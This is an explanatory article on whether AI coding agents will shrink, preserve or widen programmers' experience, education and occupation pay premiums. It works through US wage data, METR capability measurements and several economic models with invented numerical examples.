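# Will AI coding tools shrink the pay advantage of experienced programmers?

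## What the skill premium is and how it is measured

A skill premium is the extra pay that more skilled workers earn over less skilled ones, usually expressed as a percentage. Programmers in the United States have long earned far more than the typical worker, and experienced programmers far more than beginners. Language models, which are AI systems that can write both prose and computer code, could reduce these premiums because programmers are paid partly for their ability to write code. Whether the premium shrinks, holds or grows depends on whether it compares programmers with other workers or experienced programmers with beginners.

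The experience premium is the percentage by which experienced programmers out-earn beginners in the same occupation. The education premium is the extra pay that goes with more schooling or a relevant degree. The occupation premium is the extra pay of programmers over comparable workers in other occupations. These can move in different directions. Suppose AI tools cut every programmer's pay by a fifth. The occupation premium falls, but the experience premium stays where it was, since junior and senior pay shrank in proportion. Or suppose employers start paying self-taught programmers the same as computer science graduates. The education premium is then gone, although a senior programmer may earn exactly what she did before. ("Junior" and "senior" mean less and more experienced professional programmers. Researchers draw the line in different places, some by years of work and some by age.)

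### What programmers earn

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, part of the US government's handbook of occupations, gives a median wage for software developers of $135,980 in May 2025. The lowest-earning tenth made less than $82,460 and the highest-earning tenth more than $214,670. The median developer earned about 2.7 times the median for all US workers, which was $50,980. These figures exclude the self-employed and, because they cover wages, the company stock that makes up a good part of pay at many technology firms.

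A ratio of 2.7 overstates the occupation premium, though, because the typical developer has a bachelor's degree and the typical worker does not. The gap is much smaller between developers and workers in other technical occupations that usually require the same degree. Data scientists had a median of $120,230 and information security analysts $129,180, while computer hardware engineers, at $161,740, earned more than developers. The comparison group also matters for measuring AI's effect, because if AI lowered pay for data scientists and developers alike, a premium measured between them would hardly change.

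The government also counts "computer programmers" as a separate occupation. They write, modify and test code, whereas developers work out what users need and design the software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* reports 121,200 programmer jobs in 2024, compared with about 1.7 million developer jobs a year later, and projects a 6% decline over the decade. Developer jobs are projected to grow 10%. Computer programmers' median pay was $100,390 in May 2025, and developers' median was 35% higher. In everyday speech both groups are called programmers, so a headline about "programmer jobs" may refer only to the smaller, declining occupation.

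None of these figures separates pay by experience. The gap between the lowest- and highest-paid tenths also reflects where people work and for whom. The median developer earned $164,550 at a software publisher and $132,050 in computer systems design. Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, measures the experience premium more directly in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*. Davis used official estimates of entry-level and experienced wages in 205 occupations to compute the percentage difference in each. The median premium across occupations was 40%, with premiums under 10% for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners and over 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

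The education premium is harder to measure because it requires records of both degree and pay for the same people. Even with those records, the pay gap may partly reflect differences between graduates and non-graduates that are unrelated to what they learned in class.

### What changed by late 2026

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps from a plain-language request. The nonprofit METR tests such agents on tasks that it also pays human experts to do while being timed. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put this at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of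 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. METR's test suite had gained much longer tasks by November 2026, when it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

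The other change is that non-specialists, people without programming training or a programming job, are making software with AI tools. They describe the program they want, try the result, and ask for corrections, which is called "vibe coding". In *You Don't Have To Be a Developer To Benefit From Vibe Coding*, Patterson (2026), a sales engineer at the telecoms company Verizon, describes using the method to help customers picture the company's communications platform, an old problem for its sales teams. The piece is promotional, and Patterson had studied web development, though he had not written code since 2014. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, explain that agents made more difference here than earlier chat assistants because those assistants only offered advice, while an agent can inspect a project, edit the files, run tests and revise its own work. A person still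 has to decide what the program should do and check that it does so.

### Two opposed intuitions

In August 2024, the programmer Tom MacWright suggested that programming might drift from a skilled trade to an unskilled one, with lower pay, in a passage reposted by Simon Willison (2024). Companies would hire people to write prompts, generate perhaps five versions of an application, and test all of them on users, instead of hiring engineers who try to hold a whole system in their heads.

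An employer has little reason to pay someone much more than a replacement would cost, and replacements get cheaper if many more people can produce working software. Those people could affect programmers' pay without taking programming jobs. Malo and colleagues point out that a customer who could credibly build a tool can value a vendor's product differently before cancelling any subscription, and that would eventually affect the vendor's employees. They cite a survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents. However, the spending involved is unknown, and purchased software's share of US investment rose over the same period.

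The opposite intuition is that as code becomes easier to produce, the need for people who can direct and check it will outgrow their supply, raising their pay. Davis argues for a version of this by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as the syntax of a programming language, standard methods and documentation. Practice-based knowledge, which Davis and most economists call tacit, is judgment that people gain by doing the work and find hard to write down, such as knowing which part of an old system will break if someone changes it, or which of a client's requests to talk them out of.

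Davis argues that AI reproduces codified knowledge but not tacit knowledge. Tasks that use codified knowledge are the expert part of a new graduate's job, the part that justifies the salary, but they are routine for someone with fifteen years of experience. A tool that does them cheaply therefore competes with the graduate and frees the veteran's time for work that the tool cannot do. If that is right, the experience premium should grow. The education premium could well shrink at the same time, at least for new entrants, since codified knowledge is most of what a degree supplies.

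METR's results give this argument some support. The human experts who set its task times were skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they had no prior knowledge of each task. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project. So a long time horizon shows that an agent can do what a capable newcomer can do with clear instructions, which is closer to a junior's work than to a senior's. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts that, in the November 2026 update, METR staff had models design new AI evaluations, a job with no answer key, and considered none of them useful. But the gap is closing here as well, as METR now rates the newest models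 "borderline above the bar" on this work, where a year earlier models were clearly below it.

MacWright and Davis disagree about checking code. In MacWright's account, nobody needs to judge the code because the company can try five versions on its users and keep the one they like. That may work for the layout of a shopping page, but it seems a poor way to find a security hole or a wrong number that looks right. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who was supervising a coding agent and found that one of its calculations was physically invalid even though it had passed the numerical tests. The case supports Davis's view that judgment is valuable, but the judgment came from a physicist, not a programmer. If the scarce skill becomes knowledge of the subject the software deals with, the gains may go to physicists, accountants and nurses who can now build their own tools, and senior programmers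 would see little of them.

### Why pay and jobs have to be read together

Economists call technical change skill-biased when it raises demand for skilled workers more than demand for less skilled ones. The standard example is the office computer, which took over much of clerks' filing, typing and routine arithmetic and made analysts and managers more productive. From about 1980 the share of American workers with degrees kept rising, which by itself should have made graduates cheaper to hire. The education premium rose anyway, so demand for graduates must have grown faster than supply. Other technical change, called simplification, lowers the skill a task requires. Less skilled workers gain most from it, so it tends to narrow the premium.

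That inference about graduates required data on both their pay and how many of them had jobs. If senior programmers' relative pay and employment both rise, employers probably want them more. If their relative pay rises while their employment falls, a wave of retirements would explain it equally well. Steady pay can also hide a fall in demand, because employers seldom cut the wages of people they keep and may advertise fewer jobs first.

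The recent US figures need this sort of care. Between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the time of Davis's article, total US employment grew by about 2.5%, while employment in computer systems design, a sector with many programmers, fell by 5%. Average weekly wages in that sector rose by 16.7%, against 7.5% nationally. Davis also looked at AI exposure, which is how far an occupation's tasks or abilities overlap with what AI can do, using an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. Across the 205 occupations, exposure had essentially no relation to wage growth after 2022. But the index doesn't distinguish between occupations where AI will replace people and those where it will help them, so gains and losses may cancel out in the overall result.

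Davis reasons that if AI were simply replacing workers, wages and employment should both have fallen. Davis prefers the explanation that AI substitutes for beginners and complements experienced workers. A simpler possibility is that the average wage rose because low-paid workers dropped out of the average.

That is a composition effect: a change in average pay that comes from who has a job, with no change in anyone's pay. Take an imaginary firm with thirty juniors on $80,000 and seventy seniors on $150,000. The average is

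(30 × 80,000 + 70 × 150,000) ÷ 100 = $129,000.

Now the firm loses ten juniors and does not replace them:

(20 × 80,000 + 70 × 150,000) ÷ 90 ≈ $134,400.

Average pay has gone up by about 4%, and nobody got a raise. The experience premium is 87.5% in both years.

The same firm can be used to estimate roughly how much of the computer systems design figures changes in staff mix could explain. If it lost five juniors, its headcount would fall by 5% and average pay would rise by 2.0%. If it lost ten juniors and added five seniors, headcount would fall by the same 5%, but average pay would rise by 4.9%. Wages in the sector rose about nine percentage points more than the national average, so on these invented salaries, staff mix could account for a fair part of the difference but not all of it. The sector's average is also only a loose guide to programmers' pay, because it includes salespeople and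 managers and leaves out programmers who work for banks or manufacturers.

Measuring the experience premium directly avoids that problem but creates another, because pay data cover only people who have jobs. For example, an employer might pay five juniors $60,000, $70,000, $80,000, $90,000 and $100,000, an average of $80,000, and pay seniors $160,000. The experience premium is then 100%. If the next year the employer does not hire the two juniors it would have paid least, the other three average $90,000 and the premium drops to 78%. Someone with only the pay data would conclude that beginners were catching up, even though two of the five have no job. This is a realistic worry with AI, because if agents take over the simplest junior work first, the juniors who still get hired will tend to be the strongest. The measured premium could then shrink even as the market for beginners gets worse.

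Researchers can partly correct for changes in the mix of workers by holding that mix fixed. In the first example, this means averaging the new salaries with the old weights of thirty and seventy, which gives $129,000 in both years. They can also compare people of the same age, experience and job title, or follow the same individuals from one year to the next. All of these methods rely on wages, so they miss beginners whom nobody hired. The number of employed juniors therefore has to be reported alongside their pay.

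## Models in which easier tasks let more people compete

Economists have several models of what happens to pay when a tool lets more people do skilled work. The models give different results, largely because they use different assumptions about whom the newcomers compete with.

### Larger gains for beginners can raise the premium

The usual starting point treats two groups of workers as two inputs to production and derives the ratio of their wages from how productive and how numerous each group is. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, trace the approach to Jan Tinbergen's work in the 1970s, which Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy formalised in 1992. For seniors (s) and juniors (j) the equation is

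w_s/w_j = (A_s/A_j)^((σ−1)/σ) × (L_s/L_j)^(−1/σ).

Here w is the wage, A is productivity (how much effective work one person does in an hour) and L is the number of workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily an employer can replace one group's work with the other's. The groups are substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one. The equation assumes that employers compete for workers and pay each person what one more such worker would add to output. The experience premium is the wage ratio minus one.

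Suppose seniors earn $160,000 and juniors $80,000, a wage ratio of 2 and a premium of 100%. A new tool doubles juniors' productivity and leaves seniors' unchanged, which halves A_s/A_j. If σ is 2, the exponent on productivity is one half, so the tool multiplies the wage ratio by about 0.71 and the premium falls to 41%. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is minus one, so the same tool doubles the wage ratio and seniors earn four times as much as juniors.

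The second result can arise when juniors write code, seniors review it, and neither can do the other's job. If a tool doubles the amount of code juniors write, the same number of seniors have twice as much to review. Reviewing becomes scarce relative to code, which can raise seniors' pay relative to juniors'. The larger gains for novices found in several experiments therefore do not by themselves imply a smaller premium for experience.

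The experience premium also depends on how many seniors and juniors there are. When σ is 2, doubling the number of juniors multiplies the wage ratio by 1.41, which raises the premium from 100% to 183%. So if AI turns many non-specialists into passable junior programmers, the premium rises because the newcomers compete with juniors. The premium falls if AI lets more people do senior work. In a team of fifty seniors and fifty juniors, moving ten juniors into senior work raises L_s/L_j from 1 to 1.5 and, at the same σ, cuts the premium from 100% to 63%.

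The equation's weakest assumption is that each group keeps doing the same work. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) relaxes it with an accounting identity in which the number of people a firm needs in a group equals the firm's total work, times the share it gives to that group, divided by the group's productivity. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a month and gives 40% of them to juniors, who finish ten each. It needs forty juniors. If a tool doubles their speed, it needs twenty, unless its total work grows. If seniors also use the tool to do half of the juniors' tasks themselves, the firm needs only ten.

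Something like this seems to have happened at large firms. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 companies and estimated that adopting GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, cut hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. This is evidence about hiring, not pay, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the workers who gain most from a tool will be most in demand.

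### Which task disappears

*Expertise*, a 2025 paper by Autor and Thompson, drops the fixed groups and models who qualifies for a job. It ranks all tasks on one scale of difficulty, and a worker can do every task at or below her own level and none above it. A job is a bundle of tasks, and each worker in it must be able to do all the ones that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines the skill level the job requires.

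Autor and Thompson assume that workers are spread evenly along a scale of task difficulty, each placed at the hardest task they can do. If the scale runs from 0 to 10 and a job has tasks of difficulty 2, 5 and 9, half of workers can do the task of difficulty 5 and a tenth can do the task of difficulty 9.

| Task automated | Tasks left | Entry bar | Average difficulty | Workers who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
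| None | 2, 5, 9 | 9 | 5.3 | 10% |
| The 9 | 2, 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 50% |
| The 2 | 5, 9 | 9 | 7.0 | 10% |

Automating the task of difficulty 9 makes five times as many people eligible for the job. As they enter, employment rises and wages fall. Automating the task of difficulty 2 makes nobody new eligible. Existing workers now spend half their time on the difficulty-9 task instead of a third, so they produce more and earn more. Wages and employment therefore move in opposite directions, a pattern Autor and Thompson also found in US occupations between 1980 and 2018.

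The model is less convincing about employment when the easy task is removed. Everyone who could do the hardest task, the 9, can still do it, so the pool of qualified people hasn't shrunk, but Autor and Thompson expect employment to fall. In their data, they measure an occupation's requirements by the average difficulty of its tasks, which does rise. Perhaps someone barely adequate at the hardest task can get by when it fills a third of the week, but not when it fills half.

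The effect on programmers depends largely on whether writing code was the hard part of the work or an easier part. For an accountant who knows what report she needs but has never learned a programming language, it was the hard part, and an agent that writes code removes the barrier that kept her out. For an engineer who spends the week deciding how the parts of a payment system should fit together, it may be one of the easier parts. Raymond and Dillon had a language model read job descriptions from before Copilot's launch and estimate how much of each concerned writing, testing, documenting or debugging code. The average for software engineers was 47%, the highest of eight technical roles. This measures how much of the job involved code, not how difficult that part was, but on average more than half of the described work was something else.

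Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay for general readers, suggest that both readings could be right, because basic coding might be a minor task for senior engineers but the specialised part of a junior developer's job. Automating it would then open the junior job to more people and lower its pay without making the senior job easier or harder to enter, so the experience premium would grow. Davis reached the same conclusion from the difference between codified and practice-based knowledge, but here the cause is new competition for junior jobs.

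The effect can also reverse. In Autor and Thompson's example of warehouses, inventory software first removed the tasks that took some thought, and robots may now remove the physical ones, leaving fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs. Programming could change in the opposite order. The first coding assistants completed lines and looked up syntax, which are supporting tasks for a senior engineer. Coding agents do much more, and if they take over the hardest tasks in the senior job, more people will be able to do it.

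Raymond and Dillon's results fit this account fairly well for senior engineers but badly for juniors. Firms that adopted Copilot hired as many experienced software engineers as before but became choosier. These new hires had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate. If AI had only made junior jobs easier to enter, firms should have hired more juniors at lower pay, but they hired fewer.

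One likely reason is an assumption in a footnote to Autor and Thompson's model. They assume that demand for an occupation's output is elastic, meaning that when the price falls by 10%, buyers want over 10% more of it. If demand is not elastic, productivity gains can let a firm get all the junior work it wants from fewer juniors. Autor and Thompson accept this as a plausible alternative explanation for falling employment in their historical cases.

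Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought that entering the profession was getting harder and that evaluating code now set a professional apart more than writing it did. These are perceptions, and people looking for a first job in a weak market might say the same whatever the cause. Still, they are the opposite of what a 2023 report by authors affiliated with GitHub, which sells Copilot, had projected.

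### One ladder or many skills

The accountant is far above most programmers in one respect and far below them in another, so a single scale of difficulty can't describe her well. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) keeps the assumption that workers must do every task in the bundle but gives each worker a separate skill level for each task. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends that time on the others.

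In a simplified version of Freund and Mann's model, a software job is half coding and half working out what clients need, and pay follows the average of a person's two skills. One programmer scores 9 at coding and 5 with clients, another scores 5 and 9, and both average 7. An accountant scores 1 and 9, averages 5, and stays in accounting. Once a machine does the coding, pay in the software job depends only on skill with clients. The first programmer's pay falls from 7 to 5, the second's rises to 9, and the accountant could now earn 9 as well. The accountant gains the most. Freund and Mann's estimates show the same pattern, with the largest benefits going to people who had stayed out of an occupation because they were bad at the automated task.

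Seniority comes into this only indirectly. The experience premium rises if long experience mostly makes people better with clients and at design, and falls if what set senior programmers apart was fluency in a difficult language. Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, so newcomers in their model do not lower anyone's pay. If many accountants entered the occupation, the gains would be smaller and the losses larger than they estimate.

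Both models also take the bundle of tasks in a job as given, although firms choose it. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a firm with broad jobs pays for high skill even during easy tasks, while a firm with narrow jobs needs people to hand work to one another. Suppose three tasks of difficulty 2, 5 and 9 take an hour each, and an hour of someone's time costs $10 for every point of skill. One person who can do everything costs $270 and three specialists cost $160, so splitting the job saves money if handing the work over costs less than $110. If AI lowers the difficulty of the hardest task from 9 to 5, one person costs $150 and three cost $120. Splitting then saves money only if handing the work over costs less than $30, so the firm has more reason to keep the job broad.

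Hand-offs also become cheaper, however, because the people who wait during them earn less, and that favours narrow jobs. The outcome depends on which saving is larger. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) adds a distinction from work by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu that AI can take one task out of a job if the tasks are weakly bundled, but tasks that strongly depend on each other may stay together. Coding and design could well be strongly bundled in large systems, where programmers often discover what is wrong with a design while trying to build it. They are probably easier to separate in a small tool for one office.

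### Simplification across the whole economy

In Autor and Thompson's model, a worker even slightly below a task's skill requirement produces nothing, and everyone above it produces the same amount. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) instead let workers attempt tasks they are underqualified for, though they do them less well. AI can then change a task in three ways. Augmentation makes everyone faster at it by the same proportion, automation gives it to a machine, and simplification lowers the skill it requires.

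Making a task easier helps the least qualified workers most, because the productivity loss from lacking a skill grows faster than the skill gap. Althoff and Reichardt measure skills on a scale from 1 to 7 and estimate that someone one point short of a task's requirement in one skill is 4.3% less productive at it. By their formula, someone three points short is about 33% less productive. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, the worker who was one point short becomes about 4.5% more productive, the worker who was three points short becomes about 25% more productive, and a worker who already met the requirement gains nothing.

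They estimated the penalty from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979 and records their aptitude scores, jobs and wages. Comparing how people with different skills fared in occupations with different requirements shows how large the penalty for a mismatch is, and career histories show how fast people learn. They then simulated an economy in which AI changes tasks, workers switch occupations, and prices adjust.

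In the moderate scenario for AI progress, the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%. A ratio of 5, for instance, would become 3.8. The fall is 13% if progress is slow and 33% if it is rapid. Without simplification, the ratio would rise slightly. Including the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for the workers who learn most slowly, reduces the moderate scenario's fall to 15% and its gain in average wages from 28% to 0.3%.

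These simulations cover the whole economy, and the 90–10 ratio is not one of the three premiums defined earlier. It could fall by a quarter while senior programmers still earned twice what juniors earn. The results include programmers only within the broad group of computer and mathematical occupations, which ranks nineteenth of twenty-two by predicted change in total wages paid. That may indicate a smaller occupation premium, but total wages depend on the number of jobs as well as on pay.

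The results also depend on scores assigned by language models. Althoff and Reichardt asked language models how much skill each of 19,530 tasks requires, how much it would require with AI, how much time AI would save, and whether AI could do the task alone. Two human experts agreed fairly well with the skill scores, but they checked only economists' tasks. Althoff and Reichardt also found that job advertisements in the occupations with the most predicted simplification have used less specialised language since 2022. This is encouraging, although advertisements can change for other reasons. A more basic limit for this question is that their economic model has no unemployment. Everyone who leaves one occupation finds work in another, so the model leaves out beginners whom nobody hires.

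Hosseini and Lichtinger used similar task descriptions, also scored by language models, but concluded that AI on balance widened pay gaps between occupations. In their model, AI raises an occupation's wage by making the work more productive and lowers it by letting more people qualify. They found that productivity gains were largest in occupations that already required the most expertise. Easier entry had little effect on wages in the very top occupations, because few people had enough expertise to qualify even after the requirements fell.

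Part of the disagreement comes from what each pair of researchers counted. Althoff and Reichardt include pay gaps within occupations, which simplification also narrows. They also set the elasticity of substitution between occupations at 1.57, so productivity has an exponent of only 0.36 in the relative-wage equation. If an occupation became twice as productive as the others and its number of workers stayed fixed, its relative wage would rise by about 29%. Large productivity gains at the top therefore do little to widen the wage distribution in their model.

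Programmers' place in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model is uncertain. Given its median wage, software development plausibly belongs in the upper middle of the wage range, where occupations had substantial productivity gains but also lost much of their scarcity. Data on advertised wages only partly support the entry effect so far. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of job postings in 39 countries by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey, who found that advertised wages rose where automation raised the expertise a job required but did not find a matching fall where automation lowered it.

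### Automating a rare skill

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) make the most optimistic version of the argument in *The Turing Transformation*. When a machine takes over a task that only a few well-paid people could do, those people lose their advantage, but everyone who can do the rest of the job can now compete for it. If there are many such people, total wages can rise while the original group's pay premium disappears. They call this a Turing Transformation, in reply to Erik Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap", in which machines that imitate people concentrate wealth and power.

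In their model, a job has two tasks, one that needs a rare skill and one that anybody can do. The following numbers are invented but satisfy the model's conditions. For every specialist there are two other workers, who can earn $60,000 elsewhere. A specialist doing both tasks produces output worth $100,000 a year and earns between $60,000 and $100,000, depending on how well she bargains. Then an AI system becomes able to do the specialist task, at a cost of 40% of the output's value. Splitting the job between person and machine also reduces productivity by 30%.

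Any worker can now spend the whole year on the easy task. This would double output to $200,000, but the lost productivity reduces it to $140,000, and paying for the AI leaves $84,000. If competition between firms passes all of this on to workers, each earns $84,000. A specialist who used to get the full $100,000 now earns 16% less, the others earn 40% more, and the premium disappears. The three together earn $252,000, compared with at most $220,000 before.

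If there were only specialists, adopting the AI could lower their pay from $100,000 to $84,000 and benefit nobody else. In this example the AI would not be worth adopting, but an employer could still bargain wages down by threatening to adopt it.

The example also assumes that the market can absorb much more output without the price falling. The industry used to sell $100,000 worth of output for each specialist and now sells $420,000 worth. If the extra supply halved the price, each worker would get $42,000, and people who can earn $60,000 elsewhere would stop entering well before pay fell that far. Agrawal and colleagues also leave open whether the owners of the AI would have enough market power to keep the gains for themselves.

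The assumption that matters most for programming is that anybody can do the task that remains after automation. It holds for taxi driving, one of the paper's examples. London cab drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Then phones began giving directions to everyone, which left only the driving, and most adults can drive. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018. More than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen.

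Someone using a coding agent still has to specify the program and check it. A shop owner can do both for a spreadsheet tool that only she uses, since she knows what the answers should look like and bears the consequences if they are wrong. For that kind of software, the taxi driver example is a reasonable guide to what happens to programmers. Far fewer people can tell whether a hospital's prescription system will handle an unusual dose correctly, and coding agents do not increase their number.

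## Models in which cheap code makes judgment more valuable

If coding agents make a prescription system cheap to build, people who can check it may become more valuable. Several recent models describe when this happens. They differ mainly in whether AI supplies only codified knowledge or also knowledge gained through practice.

### Two kinds of knowledge in one worker

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, build a formula for pay on the distinction between codified and practice-based knowledge. Schooling gives a worker a stock of codified knowledge, E, and years of work give her a stock of practice-based knowledge, T. AI supplies a further amount of codified knowledge, M, which simply adds to hers:

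Z = E + M.

Her output depends on Z and T:

F = [αZ^ρ + (1−α)T^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

Here α is the weight on codified knowledge, and σ is an elasticity of substitution that measures how easily codified knowledge can replace practice-based knowledge within one person's work. In the relative-wage equation, σ instead measured how easily juniors can replace seniors. Pay is proportional to output.

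In an example with three programmers, a beginner without a degree has one unit each of codified and practice-based knowledge. A beginner with a degree has two units of codified knowledge and one of practice-based knowledge, and a senior with a degree has two and four. The two kinds have equal weight. AI then gives everyone two more units of codified knowledge.

| Elasticity between the two kinds of knowledge | Education premium before | Education premium after | Experience premium before | Experience premium after |
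|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 33% | 7% | 100% | 150% |
| 1 | 41% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 46% | 21% | 100% | 78% |

The education premium falls at every elasticity. The beginner with a degree used to have twice as much codified knowledge as the one without, and now they have four units and three. For one more year of schooling, the percentage gain in pay is

r_S = λ × θ_Z × E/Z,

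where λ is the percentage that a year of schooling adds to a worker's own codified knowledge and θ_Z is the percentage rise in output from 1% more Z. AI lowers E/Z, the worker's own share of the codified knowledge she uses. If σ is above one, θ_Z rises, but always by a smaller proportion than E/Z falls. Graduates need not become poorer. With an elasticity of 0.5, the graduate beginner's pay rises by 20%, but the non-graduate's rises by 50%.

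For one more year of experience the gain is

r_X = θ_T × g,

where g is the percentage that the year adds to practice-based knowledge, and θ_T = 1 − θ_Z. AI adds nothing to T in this model, so the return to experience changes only if θ_T does. When the two kinds of knowledge are complements, plentiful codified knowledge turns practice-based knowledge into the bottleneck, and θ_T rises. When they are substitutes, θ_T falls.

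The prediction that experience gains value, unlike the prediction about schooling, requires the two kinds of knowledge to be complements, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume but do not test separately. There are some reasons to believe this assumption. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that no set of written instructions is complete, so people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret and adapt them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate an elasticity of substitution of just 0.25 between AI and human effort in producing software. At that elasticity, if each accounted for half of the value at first, doubling the AI input relative to human effort would raise the human share to 89%. But human effort includes juniors' effort, so the estimate is better evidence about programmers in general than about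 experience. In the model from *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), tools for thinking replace skill at carrying out a task, and whether they complement judgment depends on the tool.

The schooling result also has a weak point, because it treats a fact the programmer learned in class as interchangeable with the same fact supplied by an agent. If she needs what she learned in class to notice when the agent is wrong, some of her schooling complements the AI, and the education premium could fall less than the table shows.

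### When experience goes out of date

Some of what a senior programmer has learned on the job is tied to the tools she learned it with. She may know how to write fast code by hand in an old framework, or which obscure settings make a particular build system work. Levy Yeyati and colleagues call this technology-specific experience and subtract its lost value from pay. The return to a year of experience becomes

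r_X = θ_T × g(X) − Ω × q′(X).

X is years of experience, q′(X) is how much technology-specific know-how one more year adds, and Ω is the fraction of that know-how's value that AI has destroyed.

People learn fastest early in their careers, so g starts large and shrinks, while the loss from obsolescence can stay the same or grow. Suppose AI raises θ_T from 0.5 to 0.6 and obsolescence takes 0.4 percentage points off the return to each year of experience. If a programmer's practice-based knowledge grows by 10% in her third year, the return to that year rises from 5% to 5.6%. If it grows by only 2% in her twenty-fifth year, the return falls from 1% to 0.8%. Her pay therefore rises faster early in her career and more slowly late in it, a pattern that Levy Yeyati and colleagues also find in US pay data.

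Her pay premium over beginners is the sum of the returns to all her years of experience, including the early ones that AI made more valuable. The premium can therefore grow even if the return to year twenty-five falls. In this example it does grow, unless the losses from obsolescence in the later years outweigh the early gains.

### AI that supplies the context

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, make nearly the opposite assumption about what AI provides. A good decision in their model takes general knowledge, which a whole community shares, and knowledge of the particular situation. One of their examples is an engineer tracing a rare bug in a live system. Most of her reward comes from getting her own system running again, and the fix is highly specific to it. AI in their model supplies this context-specific knowledge. The accuracy of her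 picture of the situation is

Y = starting accuracy + accuracy from her own effort + accuracy from AI.

Each further gain in accuracy improves her decision by less than the one before, so better AI makes her own effort less worthwhile.

Acemoglu and colleagues study people's incentive to learn, and their model has no wages. But putting a similar assumption into the pay formula reverses the formula's result. If AI gives each of the same three programmers two units of practice-based knowledge instead of codified knowledge, with an elasticity of 0.5, the experience premium falls from 100% to 25% and the education premium rises from 33% to 60%.

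Programming seems to lie somewhere between the two assumptions. A coding agent can read a project's code, tests and error logs, which contain much of what a newcomer would otherwise learn by working on the project, but not what nobody recorded, such as why a client rejected an earlier design. A senior programmer's pay advantage is therefore more at risk if it comes mainly from knowing where things are in a large codebase than if it comes from knowing what the client will accept.

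### Working alone or only assisting

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) also assume that AI can acquire the knowledge people gain through practice, because it learns from examples instead of written rules. In their model, the effect on pay depends on how much the AI knows and whether it can work alone.

They start from an economy without AI in which everyone has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, the share of problems that person can solve. Less knowledgeable people take on the problems as they arrive, and more knowledgeable people help with the ones that defeat them. In a software team, juniors work through the routine requests and a senior engineer steps in for the bug that none of them can find. If each request for help takes a fraction h of the time one task takes, a senior can support

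n = 1/[h(1−z)]

juniors with knowledge z. If juniors solve 60% of problems and h is a quarter, she can support ten of them. On their own the ten would solve six problems out of ten. If she can solve 90%, the team solves nine.

The model then introduces AI with a fixed level of knowledge and plentiful computing power. An AI that can work alone takes on problems and gives advice, while one that can't only gives advice. The table shows the model's results for values that Ide and Talamàs use in their illustrations, with knowledge spread evenly across people and h equal to a half. It adds the assumptions that each person takes on one problem a year and that each solution is worth $100,000.

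| | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay of the most knowledgeable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $35,700 | $157,800 | 4.4 |
| AI solves 42.5% of problems, works alone | $26,700 | $200,000 | 7.5 |
| AI solves 42.5%, only assists | $42,500 | $155,600 | 3.7 |
| AI solves 85%, works alone | $42,500 | $200,000 | 4.7 |
| AI solves 85%, only assists | $85,000 | $123,900 | 1.5 |

A weak AI that works alone hurts beginners in two ways. It competes with them for routine work, and it draws the best engineers into supervising AI, so beginners have to get help from less able people. An AI that only assists takes no routine work from beginners and gives them cheap answers, but it competes with seniors as a source of advice. Once an AI that works alone is good enough, even beginners gain, because they can ask it for help, while people in the middle lose. For example, pay falls from about $100,000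 to $85,000 for someone who can solve exactly the 85% of problems that the AI can solve.

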